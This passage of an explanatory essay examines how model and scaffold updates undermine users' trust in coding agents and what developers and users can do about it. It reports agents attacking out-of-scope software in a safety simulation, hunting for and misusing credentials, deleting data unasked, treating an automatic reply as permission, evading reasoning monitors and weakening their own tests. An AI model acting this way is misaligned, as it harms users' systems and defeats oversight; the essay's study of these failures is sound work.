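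AISI then compared successive models from one company. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, gave three OpenAI models difficult security challenges in a simulation and counted how often each attacked software outside the scope of the test, which nobody had asked it to do. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the exact rates for the most serious outcome:

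| Model | Runs with the most serious unrequested action |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, before release | 29.2% |

Souly and colleagues designed the scenarios to draw out this behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often it happens in everyday use. In the scenarios, earlier attempts at the challenge had already failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, OpenAI's safeguards for blocking such actions. Other AI models simulated the results of all the agents' actions, so the agents reached no real systems. GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the scenarios than the other two.

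Part of the increase may also have occurred because Astra suspected it was in a simulation. It said so more often than the older models did and sometimes gave this as its reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues point out that the attacks broke the test's instructions whether or not the targets were real.

Clearer instructions helped. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most attacks in early testing, Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

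In OpenAI's own tests of more ordinary work, however, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour less often than Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 such flags (about one per 1,600 tasks) and Sol received 73 (about one per 740). But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

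Both results can be right. An update may make an agent safer in ordinary work but more dangerous in an unusual situation, and users get most of their experience from ordinary work. If a session is roughly equivalent to one of OpenAI's tasks, about 80% of people using Sol and 90% of people using Astra would get through 170 sessions without a serious incident. Hardly anyone could tell from experience that Sol misbehaved twice as often as Astra. The programmer would need 4,800 sessions without a serious incident, or more than four and a half years with the same model, to show from her own experience that the rate was below one in 1,600.

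The increase that AISI found would be just as hard to notice. If the programmer's work regularly put Astra in situations like the simulated ones, she would learn about the problem quickly, since an attack rate of 29.2% would give her a 95% chance of seeing an attack within nine runs. But if only one session in 1,000 were like that, replacing Sol with Astra would raise the overall attack rate from about one session in 16,000 to one in 3,400. About 95% of users would still see no attacks in their first 170 sessions with Astra, and they might reasonably report that it had behaved well.

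### Complacency among experts

Users also have to keep looking for something that almost never happens. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on how people monitor automated systems, found complacency in both experts and beginners, and simple practice didn't overcome it. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when the programmer writes her own code while the agent works, and as they did when Ben Vanik ran ten sessions at once.

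Their evidence comes from other kinds of automation, such as aircraft systems, so it may not fully apply to agents. A programmer may pay more attention to an agent's log, which contains varied text about work she understands, than to a dial that never moves. But the result is a reason not to assume that someone who has used an agent for a year monitors it well.

Some of what looks like complacency may also be a sensible use of time. Suppose one session in 1,600 contains a damaging action and each session has 100 actions. The programmer would have to read 160,000 actions, on average, to come across a damaging one. At five seconds each, this would take about 220 hours. If she would lose 500 hours to the damage, reading everything is worth her time only if she'd catch at least 44% of the damaging actions. It's hard to believe she would still be reading carefully by the hundred-thousandth action.

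Asking the user to approve every action doesn't solve this, because people stop paying close attention to what they approve when requests are frequent. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

### Learning from near misses

Defenders of experienced users can reply that people can learn about disasters from near misses. Users learn something when an agent tries to delete the wrong table and gets an error message, or asks to run a dangerous command and is refused, and almost no harm is done.

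People catch some dangerous actions before they happen. To test an automatic checker of agents' actions, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised. In some cases the employee had refused the action, and in others someone flagged it afterwards. The collection can't show how many such actions people miss, because it couldn't include any that nobody noticed.

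How much a user can learn depends on how many near misses she sees. Suppose there are ten for every serious incident, and serious incidents happen in one session in 1,600. At 20 sessions a week, she would see a near miss about every eight weeks, or roughly once per model. About a third of users would see none before the next release. One near miss per model helps a little, but it falls short of the long practice with feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs.

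She also has to recognise the near miss. Anthropic says that overeager actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. If the agent deletes an old table without asking and nobody needed that table, she may well be grateful for the tidying and conclude that the agent can be trusted to delete things.

The strongest argument that near misses can teach users is that some warning signs seem to recur across agents. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching for other credentials it could use. The PocketOS agent also had a credential problem and ended up using a token meant for something else. The flagged cases in OpenAI's simulation included Astra extracting a credential and using it to read Slack messages. Someone who had learned from any of these cases to stop an agent that goes looking for credentials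 would have had a useful rule for the other two, even though the cases involved models from two companies.

But users can learn that rule more easily from other people's incidents than from their own sessions. Suppose the programmer's agent searches for credentials in one session in 50, and one search in 30 leads to damage. In 750 sessions she would see about 15 searches, with a 60% chance that all would be harmless. If they were, she would probably conclude that her agent was resourceful and learn to ignore the right warning sign. She would then be worse at spotting the danger than a newcomer who had just read about PocketOS.

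Agents also cause damage for different reasons, and users may learn little about one kind of damage from a near miss of another. Anthropic distinguishes an agent that knowingly does more than the user would approve from one that misjudges what its action will affect, for example because it thinks a shared database is only for testing. The programmer might learn to spot the first from how the agent approaches a task. In the second case, the agent can behave exactly as it does when everything is fine, and the only clue is a fact about her systems, such as the database being shared.

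### Reading the agent's plan

An agent can also tell its user what it is about to do. If the programmer reads in a plan that the agent intends to delete a storage volume, she only needs to know that deleting it would be a bad idea. She doesn't need to have seen it happen before, and her general knowledge still applies after a model update.

This reply is good when the plan mentions the dangerous step. But the PocketOS agent turned to deletion after hitting an unexpected problem during a routine task, so a plan written at the start would probably have described only the routine task. To catch the deletion, Crane would have needed a new plan after the problem appeared, and time to read it before the agent acted.

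The agent's explanation can also make a bad action look acceptable. Anthropic keeps the agent's own messages from its automatic checker so that the agent can't persuade the checker to allow an action. When the company let the checker read those messages along with the results of the agent's tool calls, it got worse at catching overeager actions. A person who knows the systems involved may be harder to persuade than the checker, which is an AI model, but the analysts in Anthropic's randomized trial often accepted whichever method their agent argued for.

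An agent can also state a rule and still break it. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying". This shows that the model could state the right rules when asked, but not why it broke them. Similarly, Astra sometimes attacked a target in AISI's simulation after stating in its reasoning that the target was out of scope. OpenAI reports that models of Astra's class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning, though mainly in tests that instructed them to. It also reports that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

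Some of AISI's results do support relying on what agents say. In the ten scenarios that produced the most attacks, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person reading those requests could have refused them. In the simulation, however, every question got the same automatic reply telling the agent to use its best judgement. Astra treated that reply as permission in 44% of runs.

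The more dangerous model therefore also gave a supervisor more chances to stop it. But Souly and colleagues found that Astra also often attacked without asking. A user who had refused several of its requests might conclude that it always asks before doing something serious, and so watch it less closely when it made no requests.

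## Whether developers and users can prevent or soften the break

Any worthwhile update causes some loss of calibration, because fixing a mistake that users had learned to expect makes their expectation false. But an update need not introduce new errors in the tests the programmer no longer reads. A developer might train the new version to avoid such errors, let her put off the update, or show her what has changed. She can also re-test the agent herself, or arrange her work so that its mistakes do less harm.

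### Training the new version to keep old successes

Bansal and colleagues tried to make updates more compatible by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. The usual loss *L* is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability, whatever its predecessor did. They added a penalty *D*, which they call dissonance:

$$L_c=L+\lambda D$$

*D* equals *L* on examples the old version got right and zero on all others. The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight compatibility gets. With λ at 2, an error on an example the old version got right counts three times as much as the same error on any other example.

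Bansal and colleagues tested a loss function that gives extra weight to the old version's successes on the classifiers for reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths. Up to a point, they could make the new version more compatible with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could make it perform worse. Judging by the formula, one reason may be that the extra weight leaves relatively less for the old version's failures, where most of the improvement has to come from. Microsoft's page on the research links to an open-source library of such loss functions, so developers of classifiers can try them easily.

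In another variant, the new version learns to imitate the old one's probabilities, but this also copies the old one's mistakes. Echterhoff and colleagues' method, MUSCLE, also uses the old version's probabilities. It applies to language models that a developer has fine-tuned for one task with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer first trains an adapter for the new model in the usual way, then trains a copy of it further. Where the copy correctly predicts the next word or part of a word in the training text, this further training pulls it towards the ordinary new version's probabilities, and everywhere else it pulls it towards the old version's.

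| Update | Test | New errors, ordinary update | New errors, MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2 | HellaSwag | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2 | HellaSwag | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Llama 1 to 2 | GSM8K | 8.5% | 7.6% | 33.1% | 36.7% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5 | GSM8K | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

The method's best result, in the first row, is a 40% cut in new errors, to 6.1%. Much of that cut may have come from better accuracy, which would still benefit users. Errors of all kinds fell by 24%, and the same proportional fall in new errors would have brought them down to 7.8%, more than half of the way to 6.1%. The last row shows that learning from a very poor old version can make the new version worse. Phi 1 got only 3% of the maths problems right, so there was little to learn from it.

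No developer seems to have reported using such a method on a current agent, though some may use related methods without publishing them. Each MUSCLE adapter serves one task, while the programmer's agent does many kinds of work, and the method can't yet handle an update that changes the model's vocabulary. Newer research still deals with simpler systems. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) concerns image classifiers that learn new categories. They face a similar trade-off, since protecting the old categories can make a classifier worse at the new ones.

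A developer could also keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu demonstrate this on a small scale with open models. It is hard to tell which requests are risky, because no single signal worked best across tasks and updates. Confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths. On harder maths and code, comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same answer helped more often. Combining several signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. The developer also has to pay to run two models.

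### Staying on the old version

The programmer can avoid a model update for a while by using a pinned version, a fixed copy of a model that stays available after newer ones appear. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice before the company retires a public model, down from at least six months in an earlier edition of the page. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised ones such as its Codex coding models, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods, and some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model shuts down.

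In practice a pinned model lasts a little over a year. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 14 months after its release. A programmer who pinned it could have kept it through five newer Opus releases. At two database changes a week, she would have seen about 120 changes and, if one in six failed, about 20 failures. She could then estimate the true failure rate at between about 10% and 24%, compared with 4% to 43% after only 60 days.

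She would also have gone without 14 months of improvements. Suppose a newer model would have halved her database failures. Pinning then left her with about ten extra failures, but she probably caught them because she reads every database change. A few new errors in tests she doesn't read could easily have been worse. The case for pinning is weaker if the newer model is less likely to do serious damage, as Anthropic claims for Opus 5.5, and stronger if it is more dangerous in some situations, as Astra was in AISI's simulation. She can't tell which applies from her experience with the old model.

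Developers have a reason to retire old models. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the cost and complexity of serving models to the public grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The company has promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as it exists, and hopes to offer old models again one day, but neither helps users who lose access to a pinned version in the meantime.

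People who use an agent through an app may have much less time. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release. API customers can keep using the model until April 2027.

Pinning the model also leaves the scaffold free to change. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one fixed model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent's scaffold, on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, and some early releases did better than later ones. Later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. With only 50 tasks, a change of a few percentage points between neighbouring releases would be hard to detect, and the overall share doesn't show which tasks had different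 outcomes. Still, someone who pinned the model would have ended up with an agent that worked quite differently.

The programmer could also pin the scaffold, as some users recommend, provided it doesn't update automatically. She may have less control if the maker runs it. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, announces a service in which the company manages the Codex scaffold, including how it condenses long conversations. In Qwen Code, changes to context management, which controls what the model sees, were among the changes that most often accompanied a drop in quality.

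### Showing users what changed

If an update will bring new errors, the developer could try to retrain users. Because the developer is unlikely to know what each user believes, the training would have to cover everything that anyone might need to relearn. Bansal and colleagues thought that compatible updates would reduce this effort, but also that a good explanation of the change could make a partly compatible update worth releasing. Retraining is even harder if the new errors follow no rule that a person could state or remember. Even with the simple rules in Bansal and colleagues' game, one worker needed about 45 rounds to learn one.

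Even a bare notice that something has changed can be useful. With one, the programmer's colleague, who reads every test, could have adjusted in less than half a day instead of about six weeks. But he couldn't have learned from the notice whether the agent had got better or worse.

A demonstration might. In Solomon and colleagues' grid experiment, chance decided what people saw after each of their five rounds of corrections:

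| Group | People | What they saw after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A text notice, after which the new version took over automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both versions on the board they had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both versions on a board picked at random |
| Contrast | 73 | Both versions on the board where their scores differed most |

People learned about roughly what they were shown. The contrast group did much better than the same-board group at rejecting updates that hadn't improved the agent's average score over all 18 boards. But when an update was an improvement, the same-board group picked the better version for the board they had corrected 89.8% of the time, against 77.7% for the contrast group.

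The contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored 9.8 on average, compared with 9.0 for the random-board group and 8.1 for the control group. The random-board group is the fairer comparison, because the control group couldn't refuse a bad update. Yet the contrast group weren't significantly more satisfied with their demonstrations than the others, and the same-board group rated theirs higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. A developer who chose demonstrations by asking users what they liked might therefore pick the less informative kind.

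The method would be harder to apply to the programmer's agent. The researchers could score both versions on every board, so they knew where the scores differed most. The agent's developer could do the same only for tasks whose results it can check, and it might prefer to show tasks on which the new version looks good. The largest difference can also mislead users, because a version that is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one could seem much worse overall, even if it were better on average. The participants also weren't experts, though that may matter less here, because few people are experts in a newly released version.

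### Re-testing with thirty familiar tasks

The programmer can also make her own comparison. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before switching, and Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* suggests side-by-side comparisons before a model retires. (OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its own evaluation dashboard and directs customers to a separate tool, Promptfoo.)

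Suppose she saves 30 tasks that the old agent completed correctly, along with a way of checking each result. After every update she turns off auto-approve, reruns the tasks on a copy of her systems, and turns it back on only when all 30 pass. By the same reasoning as for her clean record, 30 passes rule out a failure rate above about 10% on work of that kind, with 95% confidence. They don't rule out much below that:

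| New agent's true failure rate | Chance that all 30 tasks pass |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 4% |
| One in six | 0.4% |

This check would almost certainly catch an agent that had become as bad at tests as the old one was at databases. It would often miss smaller declines and raise many false alarms. An agent whose failure rate stayed at 2% after the update would have a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 30 tasks.

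When a task fails, she should run it several more times on both versions, which she can do only while the old one is still available. She shouldn't rerun the whole set until it passes, because an agent with a 5% failure rate has a better than even chance of passing the set within three attempts.

Her choice of tasks matters as much as their number. If she spreads them evenly over ten kinds of work, she has three of each, and three passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. She would do better to use most of them on tests, because she reads every database change anyway. She can't learn much about rare damage from any set of 30 tasks. An agent that does something seriously harmful once in 1,600 tasks would get through all 30 without incident 98% of the time.

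If she needs ten minutes to check each result, one round takes five hours. With a new model every 60 days, she would spend about 30 hours a year, which seems reasonable for someone who relies on the agent daily. She couldn't repeat the checks by hand after every scaffold update. The five scaffolds that Ben Sghaier and colleagues examined averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, so rechecking even the least frequently updated one would take seven or eight hours a week.

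Automated checks would help, and a developer could run them once for all its users. But in Qwen Code, every specific decline the researchers documented had passed the project's existing automated checks, which tested whether the software worked, not how well the agent did its job.

Checking the steps of a task as well as its result may also help. *AgentEval* (2026) scores each step of an agent's run. In simulated model updates, it found 94% of the declines in quality, and 88% of its alarms were correct. Tests that looked only at the final result needed four times as many cases to be as sensitive. After one team reworded an agent's instructions, the tool flagged a drop in quality at the step that looked up accounts, and the team reversed the change within hours. The alarms were less clear-cut in real use. Of the 23 raised during a pilot, eight were genuine, 12 borderline and three false.

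### Making mistakes less costly

The programmer can also rely less on predicting the agent's mistakes. If the agent works on a copy of the database and has no password for the live one, it can't delete the live billing column, whichever version she is using. She should set such limits outside the agent where possible, for example in the permissions of the database's own accounts. An instruction not to touch live data depends on the model following it, and a permission rule inside the scaffold may not cover a new tool that an update adds.

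Backups that the agent can't reach reduce the experience a user needs with a new version before running it unwatched. With a possible loss of 500 hours, the programmer needed 1,500 clean sessions to justify doing so. If a backup cuts the loss to five hours and each session still saves her an hour, she breaks even at one wipe in five sessions. Fourteen clean sessions are enough to rule out a higher rate, and she completes that many in less than a week. She has to test that she can restore the backup, though, and a backup can't undo a message the agent has sent or the exposure of a password.

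Limits also cost her some of the agent's usefulness. If it can't touch the live database, she has to apply every change herself.

Tests of existing features can catch ordinary mistakes without anyone having to expect them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, agents broke something that had worked before in 1,329 cases, and a test of the older behaviour failed in 1,251 of them (94%). That figure probably overstates how many breaks tests catch, because the researchers used tests to find the breaks and wouldn't have counted one that no test covered. The agents in the study also never saw the tests, whereas the programmer's agent writes hers and could weaken a test in the same session in which it breaks the feature.

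Backups and permission limits won't reveal a bad test either, because she allows the agent to write tests. But she can read a sample of them. If one in five of a new version's tests were bad and she read two of the 20 it wrote each day, she would have an 89% chance of reading at least one bad test in the first working week.
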